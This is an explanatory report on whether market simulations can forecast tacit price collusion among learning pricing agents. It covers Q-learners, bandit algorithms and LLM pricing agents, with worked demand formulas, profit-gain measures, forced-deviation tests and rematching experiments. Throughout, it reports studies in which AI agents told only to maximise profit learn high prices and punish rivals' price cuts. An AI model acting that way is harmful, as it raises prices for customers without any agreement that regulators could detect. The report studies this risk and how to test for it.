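# Can Market Simulations Predict Collusion Among Learning Agents Before Deployment?

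## Tacit collusion, pricing agents and what a simulation would have to predict

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices, often many times a day and often in response to rivals' prices. Hotels and airlines have used simple versions for decades, and online marketplaces brought them to small traders. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

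Newer pricing programs learn to set prices on their own. When researchers run them against each other in a market simulation (a computer model of demand, costs and rivals), prices often rise above the competitive level, even though the programs were not instructed to raise them and cannot communicate. Competition authorities worry that the same will happen in real markets. A simulation costs little and harms no customers, so it would be a convenient way to catch the problem before a firm deploys such a program, provided its results carry over to real markets.

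### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to keep prices up. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to match a price cut and expects to earn more from the high price than from a brief gain in sales. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) describes competitors who coordinate without communicating, "by recognising their mutual interdependence".

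Economists usually don't treat high prices alone as collusion. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as firms' common use of a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping its price up and answers a price cut with a period of low prices, so that cutting is unprofitable. By this definition, high prices are not collusion when they result from a government price floor or from a program that has misjudged demand. Calvano and colleagues stress the difference between collusion and mistaken pricing because firms would soon drop a badly mistaken program, so it would not become a concern for competition authorities.

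*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a wider definition that includes any supracompetitive outcome (one above the competitive level) that learning algorithms produce without human design. The choice of definition matters for a forecast because a high price sustained by punishment may well survive a rival's attempt to undercut it, while one that rests on a mistake lasts until someone exploits or corrects the mistake.

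Under competition law, whether supracompetitive prices are illegal depends mostly on how the sellers reached them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and US courts take those words to require an agreement. The Act, as Judge Richard Posner wrote, "does not require sellers to compete". In practice, the courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. In Harrington's account, communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to supracompetitive prices, but only the communication is illegal.

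Part of the reason is practical. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road raise their prices on the same morning. Wholesale petrol may have become more expensive, or one station may have invited the other to collude and the other accepted. Both explanations fit the prices, and a court cannot observe what the managers were thinking. Finding a remedy is also difficult because, as Judge Stephen Breyer argued in 1988, a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

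Software has not changed how authorities treat explicit price-fixing. When poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and used pricing software to implement them, the American and British authorities treated them as ordinary price-fixers. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) finds only a limited number of cases involving pricing algorithms, most of them of such traditional kinds. Programs that learn tacit collusion on their own leave no agreement for investigators to find. Some lawmakers, including California's, have begun to respond, but pure tacit collusion remains largely lawful.

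### Two kinds of pricing agent

Reinforcement learners start out knowing nothing about the market and improve by trial and error. Much of the research uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a row for each situation (typically the prices that everyone charged in the last round) and a column for each price the seller could choose next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from choosing that price in that situation. If two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, there are four situations and two choices, so the table has eight cells. After every round the program adjusts the cell it has just used:

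new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the chosen price, π is the profit just earned, δ is the weight on future profit, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks one at random because it cannot learn about prices it never tries. Training can take hundreds of thousands of rounds. The learners that Calvano and colleagues trained ended up charging high prices and punishing price cuts.

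An LLM pricing agent skips that training. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that receives market data as text and answers with a price. Fish and colleagues give the model a prompt each round containing an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the product's unit cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices with the firm's own sales and profits, and the model's own notes from the previous round. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The researchers don't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival is also software. Its only memory between rounds is the text in the prompt. A firm can use such a model immediately because it can already price sensibly. The researchers name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the early adopters of generative AI in pricing.

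### The standard simulated market

Calvano and colleagues tested their learners in one particular market. Fish and colleagues kept it for language models, and so did *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a paper in favour of testing such agents before firms may use them. Two firms sell one product each. In every round both choose a price at the same moment, then see what the other charged and what they themselves sold, and play again. Demand follows a logit formula, a common way to model buyers who choose among similar products. Firm 1 sells

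q₁ = 100 × exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / ( exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

and earns

π₁ = (p₁ − c₁) × q₁

where p is the price, a the quality of the product and c the cost of one unit. The parameter μ measures differentiation: when it is small, buyers see the products as nearly the same and a small price gap sends most of them to the cheaper one. The outside option, a₀, is the appeal of buying neither. The usual values are a = 2 and c = 1 for both firms, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0. The factor of 100 comes from Fish and colleagues, who thought a language model would find "80.4 units sold" more natural than 0.804. It makes no difference to the economics, and it lets one picture 100 shoppers who each buy from one firm, from the other or from neither.

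The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no firm can increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of a firm's profit to zero gives p − c = μ/(1 − s), where s is the firm's share of the 100 shoppers. For two identical firms, the Nash price is 1.473. Each firm sells 47.1 units and earns 22.30 a round, and about six shoppers buy nothing. Even at this competitive price, firms charge 47 per cent above cost, because the products differ and each firm has some customers who prefer its product.

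The benchmark for full collusion is the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner of both products loses nothing when a customer switches between them, so the s in the formula becomes the combined share, and the price that solves it rises to 1.925. At that price, each product sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75, and 27 shoppers buy neither. Full collusion raises the price by about 31 per cent and profit by about half.

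Researchers place an actual result between these benchmarks with the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the monopoly level. The price index is the same fraction with prices in place of profits. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, two agents ran on a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a plain instruction to maximise profit. They averaged a price of 1.669 and a profit of 27.36. Their profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.44. Their price index was (1.669 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.43.

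The near match between the two figures is something of a coincidence. Two firms that both charged exactly 1.669 in every round would earn 29.52 each, a profit gain of 0.63, because profit climbs steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out towards the monopoly price. The agents earned less, presumably because their prices varied over time or differed from each other. The two measures can also give opposite results. If both firms charged 2.40, each would sell about 14 units and earn about 20.1. The price index would be 2.05 and the profit gain −0.19, so anyone who looked only at profits would mistake this for fierce competition, even though shoppers would be paying far more than a cartel would charge.

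Both measures require the demand formula and the costs. A simulation's designer knows these, but an outside observer of a real market does not, so a forecast of profit gain is hard to check even after the agents are deployed.

### Why a high price can hold

In a single round, the monopoly price is unstable. If firm 2 charges that price, 1.925, firm 1 earns the most by charging about 1.662, which wins it most of the customers.

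| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the Nash price, each | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.30 |
| Both firms at the monopoly price, each | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| Firm 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 62.2 | 41.17 |
| Firm 2 in that same round | 1.925 | 21.7 | 20.1 |

Repetition changes the sum, because firm 2 can respond. The easiest response to analyse is a grim-trigger strategy: charge the monopoly price until somebody undercuts it, then charge the Nash price for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Write C for the collusive profit, D for the profit in the round of the price cut (the deviation) and N for the Nash profit. A firm that keeps its price up earns C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns D once and N ever after. Keeping the price up pays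 if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the minimum discount factor:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

In the standard market, the minimum discount factor at which keeping the price up is worthwhile is (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.30), or about 0.39, which agrees with the "about 40%" that Calvano and colleagues report. At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the price up is worth 67.5 and cutting it is worth about 63.5. At 0.3, keeping it up is worth 48.2 and cutting it is worth 50.7, so cutting is more profitable. The threat to charge the Nash price is also credible, because once each firm expects the other to charge it, neither gains by charging anything else.

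*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers identical products, where a tiny price cut captures the whole market. Two firms then need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to sustain collusion, and n firms need at least 1 − 1/n, so adding a third firm raises the threshold to 2/3. The threshold is lower in the logit market mainly because a price cut there wins only some of the rival's customers.

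A discount factor of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of about 150 per cent between one round and the next, whereas firms that change prices weekly or hourly discount the next round very little. With grim trigger, almost any real pair of firms could therefore sustain the monopoly price in this market. They could also sustain a lower price, such as 1.669, which needs a discount factor of only about 0.15. Or they could charge the Nash price for ever, which is an equilibrium however patient they are.

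According to the folk theorem in game theory, a repeated game has many equilibria, both competitive and collusive, if the players are patient enough. Theory can list them, but Ivaldi and colleagues write that "so far it does not predict which of these equilibria will emerge". The difficulty remains when programs learn their strategies, because each program's best strategy depends on what its rivals do, and the rivals are still changing. Harrington notes that the learning process may never settle and that, if it does, the end point "is not uniquely determined".

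*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, covers families of algorithms that provably reach the equilibrium of the single-round game, and *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves a rule for which equilibrium learning selects. But a theorem covers only learners that meet its assumptions. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues judged it infeasible to analyze reinforcement learners in pricing games mathematically, so they ran the programs and observed what happened. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic pricing as a way to select one equilibrium among many. Simulation is one way to find out which equilibrium is selected.

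### What "predict" could mean

The least demanding claim is that collusion is possible, meaning that some agent told only to make money can reach and hold high prices without communicating. One clear case is enough to support this claim, so Calvano and colleagues could offer a proof of concept in a market as simple as this one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that simple test markets probably understate collusion, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that help sellers coordinate. But real firms also have cost shocks that their rivals cannot see, which make it hard to tell a hostile price cut from an innocent one. Calvano and colleagues list such shocks among the things they left out. It is therefore unclear whether simple markets understate or overstate collusion overall, which is a problem mainly for claims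 stronger than possibility.

A simulation might also predict whether a given change raises or lowers collusion. It can do this even if it gets the level of collusion wrong, as long as nothing it omits reverses the effect. Some of these predictions can be checked independently. The threshold of 1 − 1/n implies that more sellers make collusion harder, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments confirm this, while most studies of algorithms stop at two firms. No theory of oligopoly predicts the effect of rewording a prompt, so that prediction would rest on the simulation alone.

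Much more has to be right for a simulation to forecast a level, such as a profit gain of 0.44 or a price 13 per cent above the competitive one, in a particular market. The simulated demand and costs must resemble the real ones, as must the rivals, their software, and the instructions and data that the firm gives its own agent. Economists have fitted logit models to real sales in many industries, but the standard values of 2, 1 and 0.25 are a convenient baseline, not an estimate for any of those industries. An authority would need a forecast of level to weigh the harm to customers against the savings from automation.

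The hardest claim to support is that collusion will not occur. Behavioural certification, under which a firm may deploy an agent only if it prices acceptably in prescribed tests, relies on this kind of claim. The claim has to hold for every rival the agent will meet and every setting its owner may choose, for as many rounds as the agent stays in use, but any set of test runs samples only a few of those combinations. One simulated cartel is enough to show that collusion can happen, whereas even a thousand competitive runs are evidence against it only in markets that resemble the test. Mathematical proofs can close part of that gap for algorithms that provably reach the single-round equilibrium. Language models, which Fish and colleagues call "randomized black boxes", can be judged on little besides their behaviour.

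## What Q-learning agents do in simulated markets

Economists have studied Q-learning so much partly because a researcher can look up in the program's table what it would do in any situation. Firms' practices don't explain this interest, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. The method is useful for forecasting because researchers can change one detail of the learning program at a time and see how far the simulated price moves.

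### One round of learning

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each of the two sellers chooses from 15 prices, which run from 1.43 to 1.97 in equal steps of just under 0.04. This range extends slightly below the Nash price (1.473) and slightly above the monopoly price (1.925). A state is a pair of last-round prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The program can respond to each state with any of the 15 prices, so its table has 3,375 cells. Each cell starts with the long-run profit that its price would earn against a rival who picks prices at random.

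In each round the program picks a price at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate in the row for last round's prices. This exploration rate shrinks with the number of rounds played, t:

ε = exp(−βt)

In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so two thirds of the choices are random after 100,000 rounds, about 2 per cent after a million and 0.03 per cent after two million.

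To see an update at work, take the experiment's learning rate of 0.15 and discount factor of 0.95, and suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78 for a while. With 100 shoppers, each earns about 32.3 a round, and 32.3 a round for ever is worth 32.3/(1 − 0.95) = 646. Now the program tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78. It earns about 35. Suppose that the cell for this price cut held 640, and that the best estimate in the row for the new pair of prices is 620. Then

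new Q = 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (35 + 0.95 × 620) = 637.6

The cut earned almost 3 more than keeping the price would have, but the program lowers its estimate of the cut's value because the row it leads to is worth less. If the program tried the cut many times while the rest of the table stayed the same, the estimate would settle at 35 + 0.95 × 620 = 624. That is well below 646, so the program would keep charging 1.78. If the rival had never reacted to price cuts, the next row would be worth at least 646, the estimate would approach 649 or more, and the program would learn to undercut.

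So the outcome depends on that 620, which the program estimated while its rival was still learning. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best strategy for a single program in an unchanging environment if it explores enough, but there is no such guarantee for two programs that learn against each other.

### What the programs ended up charging

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They counted a session as finished once neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking about 400,000 rounds when the programs explored little, several million when they explored a lot, and an average of 850,000 at intermediate levels of exploration.

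The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the exercise with 1,024 pairs and found an average price index of 0.67, or a price of about 1.775, which is 20 per cent above the Nash price. The two results are similar, because a price two thirds of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level produces more than 85 per cent of the possible profit gain.

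Results varied considerably between sessions. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, only 28 per cent of sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In another 37 per cent, the sellers' prices were constant but different, and in the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two rounds. In the replication, the range within one standard deviation of the average price was about 1.69 to 1.86. A forecast from a single run would be unreliable, even if the program and the market were known exactly.

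If high prices come from collusion, they should disappear when collusion is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by reducing the weight the programs gave to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, just under the 0.39 that a grim-trigger strategy needs to sustain collusion, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and the coarseness of the price list can account for up to 12 percentage points of that. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, also ended up close to the competitive level.

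They then changed the market, one feature at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms, fixed demand | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost lowered from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

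The fall in profit gain with more firms agrees with theory, but it is gentler than in early laboratory experiments with people, who often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Part of the fall comes from poorer learning. A third firm expands each program's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to over 750,000, so the program learns less about each cell from the same amount of exploration. When three firms explored for longer, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 per cent, which suggests that poor learning caused about half of the apparent effect of the third firm.

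When firms had unequal costs, the programs gave the less efficient firm more than its share of the gain from high prices, although joint profit would have been higher if the lower-cost firm had sold more. This division, rather than a failure to coordinate, explains part of the fall to 71 per cent. Random entry and exit reduced collusion the most, even though the visiting firm stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these complications separately, whereas real markets have all of them at once.

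### The forced price cut

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other program kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next round.

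The rival immediately cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, or 13 per cent, however large the forced cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

The researchers interpret this as a learned reward-punishment scheme. Their best evidence comes from small price cuts. If the system were merely drifting back to its resting point, prices would have started to recover immediately, but both prices first fell further, below the forced price. Settings that produced harsher responses also tended to produce higher profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same drop in the rival's price in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, though they reject the interpretation that it is punishment.

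### Sellers that take turns

Two programs rarely change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, let the sellers take turns. Each seller sees its rival's current price before choosing its own, and that price is the only information in its state. The products are identical, costs are zero, and buyers want 1 − p units at price p, so the monopoly price is 0.5.

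With seven possible prices between 0 and 1, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could have done better against the other's strategy. In 241 of them, the sellers reached the monopoly outcome. When one seller was forced to cut its price in these runs, prices spiraled down and then jumped back up, and the seller that had cut lost money overall.

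With 25 possible prices, almost no run reached an equilibrium. Instead, the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. In any given run, the same firm always made the costly jump, and the other took advantage of it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. The finer price list therefore changed the forecast from stable prices to price cycles.

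### Learning from prices the program did not charge

After each round, a standard Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it charges 7 and sells nothing because its rival charges 6, it adjusts its estimate for 7 but not for 5.90, which would have won the customers. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares this program with one that calculates what every possible price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updates all its estimates.

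In the simulated market, two sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 2, and buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 10. The monopoly price is 10, and the Nash price is just above 2. In the first comparison, the programs have no memory and give no weight to future profit, so they have no way to punish a rival and no incentive to do so.

Programs that updated their value estimate only for the price they had charged settled at a median of 8.34 over 100 runs, and no run ended below 5.06. Programs that updated their estimates for every price settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 rounds, compared with up to 4,600 for the first group.

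The high price survives because the first kind of program updates its profit estimate only for the price it charges. Suppose both sellers charge 8.40, split the market and earn 3.20 each. A seller that cut its price to 8.30 would win the whole market and earn 6.30. But its estimate for 8.30 is low because the rival happened to charge less when the seller tried that price earlier, and it never corrects the estimate because it never tries 8.30 again. The program that updates every price raises its estimate for 8.30 after each round and soon undercuts its rival.

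The second comparison gives the programs a memory of last round's prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Both kinds of program now end up with prices above the Nash level, but their prices are still far apart. Asker and colleagues also tried a rule between the two extremes. It doesn't require the demand formula or the rival's price, only the assumption that raising a price never increases sales.

| Estimates that the program updates | No memory, no weight on the future | Memory, discount factor 0.95 |
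|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | median 8.34 | median 10.00 |
| Prices whose estimates conflict with falling demand | between 2.03 and 3.84 | median 7.50 |
| Every possible price | median 2.13 | median 6.25 |
| Highest Nash price, for comparison | 2.13 | 2.51 |

Knowing that demand slopes down removed most of the price rise when the programs were impatient. It helped less when they were patient, but it still lowered the median price more than adding a third firm, which lowered it only to 9.17. Asker and colleagues expect a sophisticated commercial program to know at least this much, so they regard the standard Q-learner as an extreme case. On that view, many published simulations overstate how much firms' own software would raise prices. There is reason for caution, however, because a well-informed program can also reach high prices when it is patient, as in the bottom right figure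 of 6.25.

### Poor exploration and linked errors

If prices stay high because agents lack knowledge, more exploration should lower them. In Asker and colleagues' market of impatient agents, prices did fall slowly as exploration increased. When agents experimented little at random over the first 10,000 rounds, the median price was 8.03. When they experimented so much that 40 per cent of their choices were still random at the end of that period, the median was 4.15, about twice the Nash price.

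Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion about a different market. Klein reports that they modelled firms that buy, store and sell energy, and that Q-learners again arrived at supracompetitive prices. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration rather than to any sophistication in the programs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this literature, also reports work in which Q-learners that explore enough do not collude.

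In Calvano and colleagues' market, exploration had the opposite effect. The profit gain tended to be largest when the programs explored extensively, up to a point, and the three-firm result improved with more exploration. Among other differences between the experiments, Calvano and colleagues' programs have memory, and their exploration fades over hundreds of thousands of rounds, which gives them time to learn how the rival responds. It is not safe to predict that more exploration lowers prices without specifying which program is exploring, for how long and with what memory.

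Hansen, Misra and Pai used bandit algorithms, which keep a running score for each price and cannot punish a rival because they take no account of what it did. The algorithms favour a price they have tried little if it could still turn out to be the best. As Klein describes the result, when demand is not too noisy, the two algorithms start to experiment at the same time, do not learn that undercutting is profitable, and end up with prices above the competitive level.

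When sellers try the same price change at the same time, the results mislead them. In the standard market, if both cut their price from 1.925 to 1.662 together, each seller's profit falls from 33.75 to about 29.3, and each learns to rate the lower price as worse. A seller that made the same cut alone would earn 41.17. Klein suspects that this mechanism may be fragile, because a similar one in an older model of quantity competition broke down after minor changes to the payoffs.

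Banchio and Mantegazza analysed the linked errors mathematically in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Cooperation corresponds to charging a high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the mechanism as correlated estimation errors between programs that learn together. Roughly, if both programs underestimate the payoff from defecting, both keep cooperating, and neither gathers the experience that would correct the mistake. According to Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Banchio and Mantegazza also found that cooperation appears only when the exploration rate is below a certain bound, and that it cannot survive if the programs update the estimates for all their actions.

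Conjeaud modelled how firms choose exploration rates for programs without memory. Each firm has a reason to raise its own rate, because its program then takes less time to find price cuts that exploit the other firm. This softens collusion, but in every equilibrium of the model both firms still earn more than the competitive profit. Firms' own choice of settings therefore cannot be relied on to eliminate collusion.

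### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of every price in every situation. Each round's experience then also changes the estimates for similar prices and situations, which speeds up learning. Conjeaud reports that Hettich's deep Q-learning agents (2021) reached results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues, but faster.

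This is some evidence that high prices are not limited to slow, table-based learners. But neural networks add many design choices, such as the number of layers and the form of the estimates, so Calvano and colleagues avoided them. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, makes the broader criticism that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems engineers face when they apply machine learning to real tasks. Dorner thinks these problems could be particularly damaging to learned collusion.

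### Which program to put in the test

An authority trying to predict whether a seller's new learning program will raise prices might have only a general description of it. A "profit-maximising learning agent" could be a program that learns only from the profits it actually earned, or one that also calculates what other prices would have earned. In Asker and colleagues' first market, simulating the first kind gives a price of 8.34, while simulating the second gives 2.13.

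Either choice can be reasonable, depending on the seller. A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices may have little to learn from except its own sales, while a large retailer with a good model of demand can do much more. Asker and colleagues expect real programs to fall between these extremes, depending on the firm's data and design budget. The right forecast therefore depends on facts about the firm's software that even a careful market simulation cannot supply.

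A test has to run the firm's actual algorithm, including details that a summary would probably leave out. Starting values matter, since the programs colluded almost perfectly when Calvano and colleagues set all the initial estimates very high and switched off random exploration. The set of prices the programs can choose from also matters, as Klein's cycles show, and so do the exploration schedule and the information available for updates.

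Predictions of an effect's direction are more reliable in some cases. More sellers meant lower prices in Calvano and colleagues' market and in Asker and colleagues', whichever way the programs learned, but the size of the drop depended on the learning method. For patient programs, a third firm lowered the median price from 10.00 to 9.17 when they updated their value estimate only for the price they had charged, and from 6.25 to 3.34 when they updated their estimates for every price.

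### Learning time and offline training

A practical objection is that no real shop would let a program learn like this, since 850,000 rounds would take about eight years if each lasted five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals. Demand, costs and competitors would also change long before the program finished learning.

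Exploration also costs money, and the standard simulation understates how much. Its 15 prices all lie near or between the Nash and monopoly prices, which the researchers calculated from the demand formula, so even a random price is fairly sensible. A real seller does not know that range and could try much worse prices. In the standard market, a seller that charged 3.00 against a rival at 1.78 would sell about half a unit per 100 shoppers and earn roughly 1, instead of the 32 it would earn by matching the rival's price.

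Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, so some collusion could appear early. Other methods would also speed up learning, and Klein suggests building a model of demand into the programs. But the choice of method can also affect whether programs collude. Asker and colleagues' programs learned about forty times faster when they could calculate the profit from every price, and they learned to compete. Hettich's neural networks also learned faster, but they colluded. We therefore can't predict whether commercial programs will collude just from their need to learn quickly.

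The stronger reply is that firms can train their programs offline in their own simulations and deploy them only when they are ready. Offline training doesn't lose a firm any customers, and a session of Calvano and colleagues' experiment takes a few seconds of computing time. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo likewise trained against itself for weeks before it faced professional players.

What a Go program learns by playing itself is useful against almost any opponent, but a pricing agent's habits may fail with a seller it didn't train with, because different pairs of sellers can learn to coordinate in different ways. Simulated demand may also differ from real demand. For these reasons, Asker and colleagues warn against treating strategies learned in offline play as a good approximation to play in a live market.

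## Whether learned collusion survives new rivals

Analysts usually test a statistical model on data they did not use to build it, because a model can fit the original data closely (in-sample) and still fail on new data (out-of-sample). A pricing agent learns from its rival's reactions, so its training partner is part of its data. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, each program faced the partner it had trained with, which makes the profit gain of 85 per cent an in-sample result. When a firm trains an agent offline and then deploys it, the agent faces rivals it did not train with, so its performance is out-of-sample.

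Researchers can imitate deployment by rematching agents. They train many pairs separately, then take one agent from each of two pairs and have them set prices against each other. They can either freeze the agents' policies, which stops the learning, or let the agents keep learning against their new rivals.

### Frozen agents among strangers

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, call everything that stays fixed during a run its context. In their experiments, the context is the sellers' costs and the random seed, which sets the random choices made during learning. They train one pair of Q-learners in each of two contexts, then match one policy from each pair against the other in a third context, with random starting prices. If profits there match those in training, what the agents learned also works with rivals they didn't train with.

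The market is the standard one, with 20 possible prices and unit costs between 1 and 1.7. Quality rises with cost, so the Nash and monopoly profits are the same for every combination of costs. In training, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the cost level. When the researchers matched policies from runs that differed only in the seed, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the frozen policies played. When the new rival also had a different cost, the profit gain fell by 72 per cent on average, and the lower-cost seller kept most of the remaining gain.

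Two pairs of agents can settle on the same high price with very different learned tables. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that such pairs returned to that price by different routes after a forced price cut. They also matched agents from different pairs and mapped every possible price path for two of these mixed pairs. None of the paths ended at the high price that both original pairs had charged.

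Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on a larger scale. They froze the tables of their 1,024 pairs, formed 2,000 random matchings across pairs, and averaged the long-run price over all 225 starting states. The price index fell from 0.669 with the training partner to 0.134 with a stranger. In the standard market, this corresponds to a price drop from about 1.775 to 1.53, compared with a Nash price of 1.473. The average price was below the Nash level in 7.4 per cent of matchings. Agents whose original pairs had converged to the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138.

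Their explanation is that exploration fades during training, so the programs come to visit only a few states around their usual prices. The rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects a handful of trials. An unfamiliar rival's prices then take the agent into those poorly trained rows. If this is right, a longer price list should weaken collusion even between training partners, because it spreads the same experience over more rows. With training fixed at two million rounds, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. But Calvano and colleagues, who trained until the policies were stable, found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices, while an index of 0.24 corresponds to only about 37 per cent. Some of the fall may therefore reflect unfinished training.

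### Whether the agents learned to punish

An agent that had learned a general rule of punishing price cuts would apply it in any market. Calvano and colleagues inferred punishment from the way prices dropped and recovered after a forced cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. This gives the rival more customers and nothing to punish, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival still cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both prices returned to their old level.

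Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars. They also found that the programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them. In game theory, an equilibrium strategy can punish any departure from the usual path, including a price rise, so these results do not rule out punishment, but they make it harder to read the price drop as a defence of high prices in particular.

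The recovery is weak evidence too. Once two tables are frozen, last round's prices determine the next ones, so from any starting point prices must settle or repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 starting states led to the same end point, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained tables with tables of random numbers. Prices returned to their earlier level in 70 per cent of trials with random tables, after 14 rounds on average, and in 99 per cent with trained tables, after about five. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but prices would often return without it.

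The 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, describes two strategies that pass the forced-cut test without being a collusive equilibrium. Each firm can charge only a high price (the monopoly price) or a low one (the Nash price). Both firms charge the low price only if, in the previous round, firm 1 charged the low price and firm 2 the high price. Both start at the high price, and the experimenter forces firm 1 to cut.

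| Round | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | 1.473 | 1.925 | 36.8 | 33.75 |
| Next round | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 33.75 |
| All later rounds | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |

When firm 1 is forced to cut its price, firm 2 lowers its own, both prices recover, and the cut loses firm 1 money at any discount factor above 0.27. Yet firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 36.8 a round, because firm 1 would never react. Forcing firm 2 to cut as well would reveal this flaw in the pair. With 15 prices there are far more deviations to test, and *Artificial Collusion* recommends including at least permanent price cuts and price rises.

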